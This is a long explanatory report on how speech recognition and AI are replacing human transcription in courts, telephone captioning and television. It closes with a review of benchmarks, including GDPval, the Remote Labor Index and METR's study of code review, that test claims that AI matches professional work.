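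Recording can save far more labour than speech recognition does. A reporter has to attend every hearing that might lead to an appeal, but a court that records its hearings has to pay for a transcript only when someone needs one. If the 332,000 unrecorded hearings in Los Angeles lasted 15 minutes each, they took 83,000 hours. Attending them all would take at least 52 reporters working 1,600 hours a year, and in practice many more, because reporters also wait between hearings and prepare transcripts.

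Now suppose the court records the hearings and people order transcripts of one in fifty. At four hours of typing per hour of audio, about four people could transcribe the resulting 1,660 hours. If software drafts halved their time, the court would need about two. The hearing length and the share of transcripts are invented, and the estimate excludes the staff who look after the equipment. Under these assumptions, recording removes the need for about 48 workers, and speech recognition for about two more.

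Machine drafts may matter more for the cost to the person appealing. At the Lectern notes that the ruling guarantees a record but leaves open who pays to have it transcribed. A poor litigant could therefore get the audio of a hearing but still lack the transcript that the appeal court expects. Human transcription of a one-hour hearing costs $47 to $165 at the prices Faria and colleagues found in 2022, while a machine draft costs about ten cents at Microsoft's 2026 price. Someone would still have to correct and certify the draft, so the saving depends mostly on how long that takes.

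### The reporters' case

Several court reporters' associations and a trade union opposed the two groups in the California case, arguing that recordings are less reliable than reporters. Working reporters and a family lawyer submitted sworn accounts of microphones that missed some speakers and of long stretches nobody could make out. The staff meant to monitor the equipment had other duties and weren't listening closely.

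These accounts describe a real weakness in recording. If a microphone fails and nobody notices, the testimony is lost, whereas a reporter who can't hear will usually know at once. But the accounts come from people with an interest in the outcome, and they don't show how often recordings fail or how often reporters make mistakes. The court said that a recording "is better than no record at all" and that equipment standards could reduce the problems, but it did not try to compare the two methods. Its answer is sufficient for hearings that would otherwise have no record, but it would be a weak argument for replacing a reporter who is available.

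NCRA also objects to losing control of the record. "Care, custody, and control are lost when AI is implemented in a courtroom," Anderson said in a 2024 NCRA statement about county courts in Ohio. A reporter writes the notes, keeps them and produces the transcript, so one identifiable person can say whether anyone has altered it. Court staff, a software company and a freelance editor may all handle an audio file. Courts can limit that risk by controlling access and keeping the original audio. Anyone who doubts a line can then listen to it, which stenographic notes alone do not allow.

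The same statement cites the 2023 murder trial of Alex Murdaugh in South Carolina, where both prosecution and defence complained about digitally produced transcripts. The case shows that a bad transcript can disrupt an important trial, but one trial is weak evidence of the usual quality of such transcripts.

The associations are defending jobs as well as accuracy. In a white paper, NCRA calls speech recognition "untrustworthy and risky for the court reporting profession". Their fear for jobs is reasonable. The California ruling permits recording only where a court has no reporter to send, but a court that can meet its obligations by recording has less reason to raise reporters' pay or keep a vacancy open. Reporters could therefore lose posts over time without being dismissed.

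### Why California is short of reporters

The two sides disagree about why the courts had so few reporters. The courts say that they tried hard to hire and that the number of licensed reporters has been falling for years. Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition and so has an interest in the shortage, has collected official figures on it. According to the state's Judicial Council, California had 4,625 active licensees in June 2025, down 25.6% since 2009–10. Only eight of the 17 training programmes open in 2010 remain.

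The state issued 121 new licences in 2023–24. At that rate, the average reporter would have to stay active for about 38 years to keep the number of active reporters at its current level.

The reporters' associations blame at least part of the shortage on the courts' management and spending. They also expect the supply of reporters to improve. California is testing remote reporting and now recognises licences from some other states. It also now certifies voice writers, who use a covered microphone and need much less training than stenographers. A reporter at the San Diego court contradicted the legal aid lawyer there, saying he knew of no recent case in which the court had failed to meet a timely request from a poor litigant.

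The Los Angeles hiring figures fit either account. In July 2024 the court had 125 vacancies for reporters. Its recruitment had drawn 549 applicants but produced only 15 offers, and hiring took 88 days on average. These figures support the courts if most applicants lacked a licence or the necessary skill, but they support the reporters if qualified people gave up or took other work while they waited.

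The Supreme Court declined to decide who was at fault, because a person without a record is in the same position whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting employment. Courts could fill the vacancies if low pay and slow hiring explain most of them, but if too few people train for the work, courts will need recordings even if they would prefer reporters. Neither side has blamed speech recognition for taking reporters' existing jobs. The prospect of it doing so might put some people off the long training, but the official figures cannot show whether it does.

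### The Irish test

Ireland's Courts Service has tested a €170,000 system, the DAR AI Assistant, that produces searchable transcripts of its court recordings. Officials worried that strong accents and local expressions would reduce its accuracy, so they tried it on audio from courthouses around the country. People then checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026).

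The Courts Service gives the word error rate as 2.2%, but 585 errors in 30,000 words is 1.95%, and a total above 30,000 would make the rate lower. A rate of 2.2% would require a total of about 26,600 words. TheStory.ie does not explain the difference.

The Courts Service may have calculated a rate for each recording and then averaged the rates. If one recording had 300 errors in 20,000 words (1.5%) and another had 285 in 10,000 (2.85%), the combined rate would be 1.95%, but the average of the two rates would be 2.2%. The Courts Service could also have used different word counts for the two figures. The gap is too small to change the conclusion that the system did well.

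Both figures are well below the 5% error rate that Philadelphia allows its reporters in their certification test, though the recordings were different. But the Irish check covered only 30,000 words, which at 150 words a minute is less than three and a half hours of speech, spread over courthouses across the country. If the checkers read the machine's text while they listened, they may also have missed some mistakes that looked plausible, as people in Harrington's experiment did.

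Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. Better microphones could reduce that problem, and the Courts Service has a separate project to improve its sound equipment. It also plans to give the software custom dictionaries for local words. TheStory.ie gives no separate error rates for accents and bad audio, so a strong accent could still cause serious problems for particular witnesses.

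The Courts Service plans a small live pilot in which judges and staff will use the system to find passages in long recordings, then listen to the original audio. A five-hour sitting contains about 45,000 words, so at an error rate of 2.2% its transcript would have nearly 1,000 errors. Most of these would not stop a judge from finding the right passage, but any of them could matter if an appeal court relied on the transcript without listening to the recording.

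A spokesman said the tool was not intended to replace external transcription services. The pilot should mainly reduce the time judges and staff spend searching recordings, so companies that produce full transcripts could keep all their current work.

### Justice Transcribe in England

The British government is considering machine transcripts as a substitute for those it now buys from contractors for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales. Victims have had to pay hundreds of pounds, and sometimes thousands, for a transcript of a trial. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that HM Courts & Tribunals Service would test the accuracy of Justice Transcribe, a system the ministry had developed, on Crown Court hearings. If the system is accurate enough, victims could receive machine transcripts free, according to the Law Gazette.

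Charlotte Schreurs, a survivor who founded the campaign Open Justice For All, welcomed the test, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts*. The Victims' Commissioner also welcomed it, in *Victims’ Commissioner welcomes AI court transcripts pilot*. Their case resembles that of the Californian legal aid groups, because people without money cannot get a record that others can buy. In England, though, the obstacle is the price of the transcript, which is what speech recognition can help with most.

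The system has to meet "required accuracy standards", according to Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS to pilot AI transcription service for court records*. The courts service does not appear to have published any accuracy results from the Crown Court test, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the software is ready to replace the contractors. A transcript that is good enough for a victim who wants to know what the judge said may also not be precise enough for a lawyer preparing an appeal.

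The ministry reports success with the same system, Justice Transcribe, in an immigration and asylum tribunal, but there it replaces the notes that judges take during hearings. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* says that early results show less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions, but it doesn't give error rates or the time saved. A judge who has heard the evidence is well placed to notice a mistake in the notes, while a victim reading a transcript months later may not have been in court to hear it.

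Probation officers also use the system to record their meetings with the offenders they supervise. In an October 2026 case study, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presents this as a way to free time for protecting the public and rehabilitating offenders. Scottish Legal News reports that it could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year. At 1,600 hours per person a year, that is the work of about 280 full-time staff. Those hours would come from probation officers who wrote their own notes, so the saving need not eliminate any transcription jobs.

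### Accuracy, law and responsibility

If speech recognition stopped making mistakes on any audio a person could understand, English victims could have cheap transcripts and Riedel could stop correcting drafts in Ohio. But section 69957 would still bar California's courts from recording a custody hearing when a reporter was available, somebody would still have to certify the Ohio transcript, and software still could not recover an answer that no microphone had picked up.

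If legislators instead removed every legal restriction and left the software as it is, courts would still have good reasons to keep people involved. Ballard objects to certifying machine text directly partly because he thinks the technology is "nowhere close" to ready. The legal requirement that a person certify the transcript therefore rests partly on a technical limitation, and better software would weaken the case for it. California's ban on recording, by contrast, kept out a technology that other courts had used successfully for years, and it left many people with no record.

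Trust in a transcript depends on more than its average error rate. A judge might accept the Irish figure of nearly 98% of words correct and still want to know whether the software got the disputed sentence right. Keeping the audio lets the judge check. It also makes the recording the authority and the machine's text a guide to it, which is how the Irish Courts Service intends to use its system.

Responsibility for errors is harder to automate. A court employee who certifies a machine's draft without noticing a dropped "not" has vouched for a false statement. If no person certifies the text, a court would need another rule for who must correct the error and pay for a new hearing. Better accuracy would make such cases rarer, but courts would still have to decide who should pay when they occur.

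American courts are still working out their rules for AI transcription. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, identified benefits and risks in a study reported in October 2026. The technology is promising for courts that want to make transcripts easier to obtain, according to the Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026).

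A bipartisan bill in Congress would set up a 15-member task force on speech recognition in the courts, FedScoop reports. The House bill (2026) refers to a litigant's "right to an accurate official court record". The task force would have 18 months to report on accuracy, cost, privacy and constitutional rights. NCRA supports the bill, and its executive director, Dave Wenhold, told the Tate Record that human expertise "remains irreplaceable".

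## Captions for telephone calls and live television

Someone reading captions on a telephone call needs to follow the conversation, and can ask the other caller to repeat anything that makes no sense. The captions do not have to serve as an official record. In the United States, a public fund pays for them, and most of the work moved from people to software between 2021 and 2023.

### How captioned calls work

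Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service, or IP CTS, is for people who can speak but have trouble hearing on the telephone. They listen to the other caller while reading captions of that person's words. Most users are older, and the service is free to them. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue into a fund, which pays captioning companies for each minute of conversation.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and television services, sets the compensation rates for captioned telephone service. Its 2024 order on those rates, *TRS Fund Support for internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation*, reports that before 2020 human "communications assistants" captioned the calls, usually by repeating each caller's words into speech recognition software, a technique called respeaking. Software was therefore already turning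 the speech into text, and the assistant mainly supplied a voice it could recognise. Once software could recognise the caller's own voice, a company could drop the assistant and keep the rest of the system.

Captioned calls also resemble Microsoft's 2016 test more closely than trials or hospital dictation do. The audio is a telephone conversation, and the software transcribes only one side, so it has little need to identify the speaker. But many people use the service to talk to relatives and friends. In 2017, all of IBM's transcribers were clearly more accurate than either company's machine on calls of that kind.

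### From the 2018 ruling to current rates

The FCC ruled in June 2018 that companies could caption calls with software alone and still collect payment from the fund. It was also trying to control costs. *FCC Further Reforms IP CTS Program*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, puts spending on the service at $892 million a year, or 80% of the fund's payments. The FCC had found that its rates far exceeded the cost of captioning, and it cut them from $1.95 a minute in 2017–18 to $1.30 in 2021–22.

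In May 2020 the FCC approved MachineGenius to caption calls without any assistants, according to its *MachineGenius certified provide IP CTS using automatic speech recognition*. ClearCaptions received conditional approval in April 2021, which let it collect payment while officials checked that its automatic service met the minimum standards, according to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021). CaptionCall received conditional approval that August and planned to start with calls for which no assistant was free, according to the FCC's *CaptionCall certified provide IP CTS using automatic speech recognition*.

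Automatic captions then took over within about two and a half years.

| Period | Automatic share of captioned minutes |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 15% |
| 2022 | 43.5% |
| 2023 | 74.6% |
| December 2023 | 85% |
| 2024, projected | 84.5% |

These figures come from the FCC's 2024 order, which also changed what companies earn from each kind of minute, so the share may have changed since then.

Until November 2024, the fund paid companies $1.30 a minute whether or not a person helped produce the captions. In 2023, captioning a minute of a call cost companies an average of $0.60 automatically and $1.04 with an assistant, so they kept 44 cents more per minute without one. The FCC concluded that the single rate gave companies a substantial incentive to limit assisted captions even when customers preferred them.

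Some customers chose automatic captions when given the option. But in December 2023, assistants handled a much larger share of minutes at companies that let customers choose than at companies that chose for them. The 85% therefore partly reflects companies' decisions and is a poor measure of how many users thought the software was good enough.

The order introduced separate rates. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an order of 30 June, sets the current rates. The table below subtracts average costs from each rate. For 2023 it uses actual costs. For both later rows it uses the costs that companies projected for 2024, which were $0.65 for an automatic minute and $1.32 for an assisted one.

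| Rates in force | Automatic rate | Left after costs | Assisted rate | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $1.30 | $0.26 |
| From November 2024 | $1.17 | $0.52 | $1.35 | $0.03 |
| From July 2026 | $0.95 | $0.30 | $1.45 | $0.13 |

If costs have stayed at the projected level, companies still earn 17 cents a minute more from automatic captions than from assisted ones. But costs may have changed, and the fund adds 23 cents to the assisted rate when the assistant earns at least $18.38 an hour. A company that qualifies for the supplement could now earn more from an assisted minute, depending on how much the higher wage costs it.

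The FCC also saw the opposite risk, that a company could put poorly trained assistants on calls just to collect the higher rate, without making the captions much more accurate. The agency reserved the right to change the rates again if that happened.

### Accuracy without an agreed standard

The FCC allowed automatic captions on telephone calls before it had an agreed way to measure their quality. The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019), which campaigns for users of captioned calls, objected that the agency had no way to evaluate any service that relied only on automatic captions. It warned that poor captions could disrupt emergency calls and leave people isolated.

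ClearCaptions reported that 89% of the automatically captioned calls it checked in June 2021 were 95% accurate, according to TLPC's *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations* (2024), a filing by a university law clinic for three groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Nagish, which captions calls with software alone, reported an average accuracy of 95% in laboratory tests. At 150 words a minute, 95% accuracy means seven or eight wrong words every minute.

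Neither figure compares software with assistants on the same calls, so neither shows whether accuracy rose or fell when the assistants left. A third company, NexTalk, said its accuracy was generally "around 85 to 95%" for business calls. TDI, one of the three groups, objected in *NexTalk* that the company did not explain how it arrived at that range.

The accuracy figures also do not show how long readers waited for captions, with or without an assistant. If captions arrive several seconds late, the reader answers late, and the other caller may start talking again or assume that the line has dropped. An assistant has to hear a phrase before repeating it, so removing that step should save time, but a recogniser may also wait for the next few words before finalising a caption.

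The FCC's 2018 ruling relied on a study by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. The three groups call that study flawed. In 2023 MITRE brought together user groups, captioning companies and academics to agree on better measures. In a June 2024 report, they recommended testing accuracy, delay, punctuation and formatting, and whether captions convey non-speech sounds. They also concluded that no single measure reflects quality for every user, and called for more research on where to set the minimum.

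Six years after the ruling, the service still had no agreed quality threshold. The FCC acknowledged that it lacked "definitive measurements of service quality", but argued that it could tell without them that it was overpaying for automatic captions. That was a reasonable basis for cutting a payment rate, but it does not show whether the cheaper captions are as good as the ones they replaced.

### The demand for a human option

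In May 2024 TDI, the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America petitioned the FCC to require a human option. *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* (2024), a notice from RolkaLoube, the firm that administers the fund, lists their requests. They asked the FCC to let users switch to an assistant at any point in a call, to finish its quality standards, and to approve no more automatic-only companies while it wrote the new rule.

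The groups expected most users to keep automatic captions for calls where they worked well. But they worried that a good average can hide the callers for whom the software fails, such as people with strong accents or speech disorders and those calling from noisy places. ClearCaptions agreed that such calls can cause problems and should go to an assistant. It already used software to decide when to transfer them.

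ClearCaptions and Nagish replied that users who wanted an assistant could choose a company that offered one. TLPC answered that nobody can change companies in the middle of a call, and that some people cannot choose a company at all. Prisons and emergency shelters, for example, can register shared devices with one provider. In January 2024 the FCC had conditionally approved Global Caption to serve prisons and jails, according to the FCC (2026). TDI's *FCC Filing Application of Global Caption Inc* reports that the company had applied to offer only automatic captions, and that the Hearing Loss Association of America had urged the agency to examine the application carefully.

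The companies' other main objections concerned confusion and cost. ClearCaptions thought that older users in particular might find the choice confusing, or pick the less accurate method without realising it. TLPC called it offensive to assume that users could not make this choice, and argued that users are the first to know when captions stop making sense.

TLPC is right about garbled captions. A reader can see them at once, so a switch button would help. It would help less with plausible mistakes, such as "fifty" for "fifteen", which are the most dangerous and give the reader no reason to switch.

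Nagish objected to the cost of building call centres and training assistants. CaptionCall offered to look into selling human captioning to companies without assistants, which would reduce that cost. CaptionCall, Hamilton Relay and CapTel all supported letting users switch. The rule would have favoured companies that already employed assistants, so their support is weaker evidence of users' needs than it appears.

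Some companies still offer human captions. In June 2025 the FCC (2025) certified CaptionCall for another five years to use both human assistants and software. InnoCaption's customers can still choose automatic captions or a live stenographer for each call, according to Hearing Health Matters' *InnoCaption Expands Accessibility With New AI-Driven Text-to-Speech Capabilities*. In 2024 the FCC refused InnoCaption's request for a higher rate for stenographers because it had no clear evidence that they produced better captions than other assistants using newer methods.

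### The jobs that went

The best direct evidence of job losses comes from CapTel, a Wisconsin captioning company. In *Notice of Mass Layoff /Staff Reductions* (Turner, 2022), the company told state officials that it expected to lay off about 246 people in Milwaukee because it had released fully automatic captions. The planned layoffs included 204 captioning assistants and 21 of their supervisors, as well as recruiters, trainers, schedulers and the call centre manager, which suggests that CapTel was winding down the whole centre.

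BizTimes' *CapTel cutting 273 jobs in Wisconsin* reported job losses at the company's Madison office as well as in Milwaukee. Levine, in *AM I NEXT?*, a personal blog about layoffs, put the total at 731 jobs across Wisconsin, Florida and Texas. At the Wisconsin and Florida offices, 539 of the people affected were captioning assistants. The blog's figure for Milwaukee matches the official notice, but its total deserves more caution.

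These announcements cover only layoffs that one company planned, so they do not establish how many people lost captioning jobs across the industry. Official employment counts do not help much, because they group captioners with court reporters. The counts also do not show whether CapTel's assistants found similar work elsewhere.

The FCC's figures provide stronger evidence, though indirectly. Between July 2021 and December 2023, assisted minutes fell from about 85% of the total to 15%. If the total stayed the same, assistants spent 82% less time captioning; if it grew by half, they spent about 74% less. Some companies may have cut hours before they cut staff, but because each assistant captions one call at a time, a drop this large almost certainly eliminated many jobs.

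### Why software replaced people here

Editing a machine's draft saves a medical transcriptionist time, but a captioning assistant has to stay on a live call from beginning to end, whether repeating the words or correcting the software's captions. An hour of conversation therefore takes an hour of the assistant's work, and the company saves labour only if it captions calls without an assistant.

The payment rules reinforce this. To earn the assisted rate, a company must assign an assistant to a single call to correct the captions when necessary. If the assistant watches several calls at once, the fund pays the automatic rate. This prevents companies from charging the assisted rate for supervision that hardly helps anyone, but it also makes it less attractive to share an assistant between calls as a cheap compromise between full human captioning and none.

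A single funder made the change much faster. Once the FCC accepted automatic captions, every company it certified to provide them could bill the same fund. By contrast, courts follow different laws in different states, and each hospital decides how its doctors write notes. The fund also paid captioning companies by the minute, so any savings on labour immediately raised their earnings. Their customers paid nothing under either method, so they had no price difference to weigh against quality.

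Users also had ways to cope with mistakes. Many could hear part of what the caller said, and all of them could ask the caller to repeat it, which is enough in many everyday calls. They usually read each caption once, so nobody had to certify the text or keep it for an appeal. An error can still do serious harm on a call to a doctor or the emergency services.

Finally, scarcity gave the assistants little protection. The FCC judged that companies could hire captioning assistants more easily than sign language interpreters, whose long training limits their numbers. Most assistants also needed no equivalent of a court reporter's licence. The fund's supplement begins at a wage of $18.38 an hour, about half the 2025 median for court reporters and captioners.

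### Stenographers and respeakers on television

Live television still uses both older methods. Stenographers use the same kind of keyboard as court reporters, and software looks up each combination of keys in the stenographer's personal dictionary. Before a football match, for instance, the stenographer adds the players' names so that a short stroke produces each one.

A respeaker listens to the programme through headphones and repeats it to a speech recogniser in a clear, even voice. Working in a quiet room removes the crowd noise, and the recogniser can adapt to one speaker. The respeaker says the punctuation aloud, marks changes of speaker and corrects mistakes while still listening. When people talk too fast, the respeaker shortens what they say. A good edit can keep the meaning while leaving out many words, but an ordinary word error rate would count those omissions as mistakes.

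Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez developed the NER model to score live captions more sensibly. Trained reviewers compare the captions with the programme and give each error a weight. A minor error, such as a missing capital letter, counts 0.25. A standard error, which leaves the reader confused or without a piece of information, counts 0.5. A serious error counts 1, because it gives the reader false information that looks believable. The score is:

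NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words and punctuation marks in the captions. E is the weighted total of editing errors, which come from what the captioner left out or changed. R is the weighted total of recognition errors, which come from the software or from mistyped keys. The usual pass mark is 98%.

Suppose two programmes each have captions with 1,000 words and punctuation marks.

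| Programme | Minor errors | Standard errors | Serious errors | Weighted total | NER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 98.5% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 97.5% |

Programme A passes despite having nearly twice as many errors as programme B, which fails because all of its errors could mislead someone. The weights follow the same idea as the expected-cost calculation for medical notes, but they vary much less. A false death toll counts only four times as much as a missing capital letter, and a programme with 20 serious errors and no others would still pass. The score also excludes delay, so reviewers have to measure that separately.

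### Rules for television and the move to automatic captions

Not all regulators set a minimum score for live captions. Canada requires live English-language captions to reach 98% on its own version of the NER model. The FCC's 2014 rules for American television require captions to be accurate, complete, properly placed and in time with the sound, but set no minimum score. They also allow for the difficulty of captioning live programmes. An American station can therefore use automatic captions without having to show that they match a stenographer's.

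Deaf and hard-of-hearing groups had raised this problem before their petition about telephone calls. In 2019 TDI and others asked the FCC to adopt measurable standards for live television captions and to clarify how its rules applied to automatic captions, which were already in use on live television. No fund pays for television captions by the minute, so there are no figures like the FCC's for telephone calls to show how much television captioning is now automatic or which broadcasters have stopped using human captioners entirely.

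The technology should be good enough for some programmes, such as news bulletins, where a newsreader speaks clearly into a nearby microphone, often from a script. On recordings of European Parliament debates, the best recogniser that Artificial Analysis tested had a word error rate of 1.7%. Even if every error were serious, its NER score would be roughly 98.3%, before any deductions for punctuation or missing speaker changes. A panel show whose guests interrupt each other would be harder, and live software has less time to use later words to correct earlier ones.

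The cost of a human captioner is also easier to justify on television, where one set of captions serves everyone watching. At the current FCC rate, an assisted telephone call costs the fund $87 an hour for one reader. If a television captioner costs $120 an hour and 10,000 people read the captions, the cost is 1.2 cents per reader an hour. A small local station with 50 caption readers would pay $2.40 per reader, so it has much more reason to switch to software.

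Television viewers have less protection from caption errors than telephone users, because they cannot ask a newsreader to repeat an evacuation route. A broadcaster could keep human captioners for emergencies and unscripted debates and use software for routine bulletins. That would preserve some of the most difficult work, but captioners who get most of their hours from routine bulletins could lose their jobs.

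## Claims that AI matches professionals at paid work

A broadcaster that wants to replace a captioner with software can score both on the same bulletin. AI companies now claim professional quality for a much wider range of work, much of which has no single correct answer to score against. For example, OpenAI advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its November 2026 announcement of its newest models.

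Researchers have tested such claims in three main ways. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared unlabelled work by AI systems and by professionals. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers judged whether a client would accept an AI system's version of a complete freelance project. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), which reports whether the people who maintain a program would accept AI-written code that had passed automatic tests.

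| Test | Tasks | Human baseline | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2016 | Telephone calls between strangers | A vendor's transcribers, at routine effort | A low word error rate |
| GDPval | Office tasks of about 7 hours | One experienced professional's version | An expert rates the AI version as good or better |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects of about 29 hours | The version a freelancer produced | Reviewers think a client would accept it |
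| METR's study | Small fixes to three open-source programs | Fixes the programs had already adopted | A maintainer would accept the fix |

In all four tests, nobody relied on the AI's output, so no mistake cost anyone money and nobody had to answer for one.

### Blind comparisons in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. They are the occupations with the highest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of American GDP, limited to those in which at least 60% of the work happens on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

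The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. An expert in the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled versions, which took more than an hour per comparison. Each AI system attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per system. The graders could sometimes guess which version came from a machine, because OpenAI's systems used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

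Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. That is close to parity, but ties count as successes, so parity is above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons between two equally skilled professionals a tie, each professional would score 55%.

Expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Careful transcribers also disagree, but speech researchers could replay the recording to check a transcript, whereas the only reference for grading a sales plan or a legal memo is the expert's preference.

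The choice of tasks probably favoured the AI systems. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to other people, on specialised company software or on knowledge that is hard to write down. Each request explained the task fully. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Success rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

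### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the AI first, reviewing its work and redoing the task if the result was not good enough:

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

The average task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing an AI version took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. If that is the share of tasks on which its work is good enough to keep, and the professional redoes the rest, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as a person, but a professional who used it would save only 11% of the time. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the professional would take longer than working without AI. The break-even win rate at GPT-5's speed is about 28%.

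But an employer may accept work that is no better than a professional's. The researchers asked more experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost, and the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human version. They called about 29% of the losing versions bad or catastrophic, which is at most 18% of everything GPT-5 produced. If an employer kept the rest, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, less than half the original 404. Hospitals made a similar choice when they adopted speech recognition that was much less accurate than a transcriptionist.

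The experts rated about 3% of the losing versions as catastrophic, meaning they could do real damage if used, for example by recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis. That is at most 1.8% of all GPT-5's work. The researchers acknowledge that their savings estimates ignore the cost of such mistakes, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 on a task that costs $361. If the reviewer misses one catastrophic version in ten, up to 1.8 tasks in a thousand go badly wrong. At that rate, the savings disappear if each failure costs $30,000 or more. A wrong diagnosis could do that much harm, though few spreadsheets could. Nobody measured how often the professionals' own work was catastrophic, so the extra risk from using AI may be smaller than these figures suggest.

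These results are for systems from 2025, which are now well behind the best. OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state-of-the-art at professional work and reports other tests, including a score of 72.6% on a test of computer use. It is therefore hard to tell how much OpenAI's flagship has improved on GDPval, the one test the company designed to compare AI with professionals across the economy.

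### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built a test called the Remote Labor Index. It contains 240 projects, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, video games and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of them for pay. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, and all 240 together were worth $143,991.

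An AI system gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished project. Three reviewers compare the result with the freelancer's version and vote on whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. The freelancers offered samples of their past work for the test, and people tend to pick good examples, so the baseline may be somewhat better than typical freelance work.

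The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so they were cheaper than average. Most of the failures were easy to see. Reviewers marked 45.6% of deliverables as poor quality, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as corrupted or unusable files, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

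By July 2026 the best score had risen to 16.1%, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the record before these results was 4.17%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses the same measure as the original study, so the scores are comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July.

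Reviewers spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, compared with more than an hour in GDPval. That is enough time to notice a corrupted file, but as AI work improves and the remaining mistakes become less obvious, reviewers working this quickly may miss more of them. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviewers to disagree more often as the deliverables get more complex, and suggest using more experienced reviewers and giving them more time.

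### Why the two scores differ

In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or presentations, while many of the freelance projects require three-dimensional models, video or interactive games, which a system has to look at or play to check. The freelance projects are also about four times as long.

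Length matters because a client usually needs every part of a project to work. If an AI system gets each part of an eight-part project right 80% of the time, and mistakes in different parts are independent, it completes only 17% of such projects (0.8⁸). At 90% per part, it completes 43%. A modest improvement on individual parts can therefore produce a jump in finished projects, so a low completion rate today is weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

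A score can depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against choosing tasks by their sector's share of GDP, because early AI revenue will be concentrated in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% on the test they built around such fields. Speech recognition results also depended on the sample, and systems that did well on Switchboard failed on recordings of dinner parties.

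These tests leave out some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with clients or a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

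### Code that passes its tests

Software should be easier to score because a program can check it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI system 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests to check whether each fix makes the program behave correctly. But these tests don't measure how easy the code is to read and work with, which matters to the people who have to maintain it for years.

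METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and showed them 296 AI-written fixes without saying who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflected personal taste or changed standards. To adjust for this, METR divided each system's approval rate by 68%, so a system with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

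Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The systems scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the automatic tests. Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to solve the original problem.

METR does not conclude that AI systems are unable to write acceptable code. Each system had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a fix after hearing the maintainer's objections. The newest system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. An earlier METR comparison used larger changes, averaging more than 500 lines compared with about 17 in the later study, but it had only 18 tasks and METR's own staff reviewed the changes. Neither study covers large changes reviewed by a program's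 maintainers.

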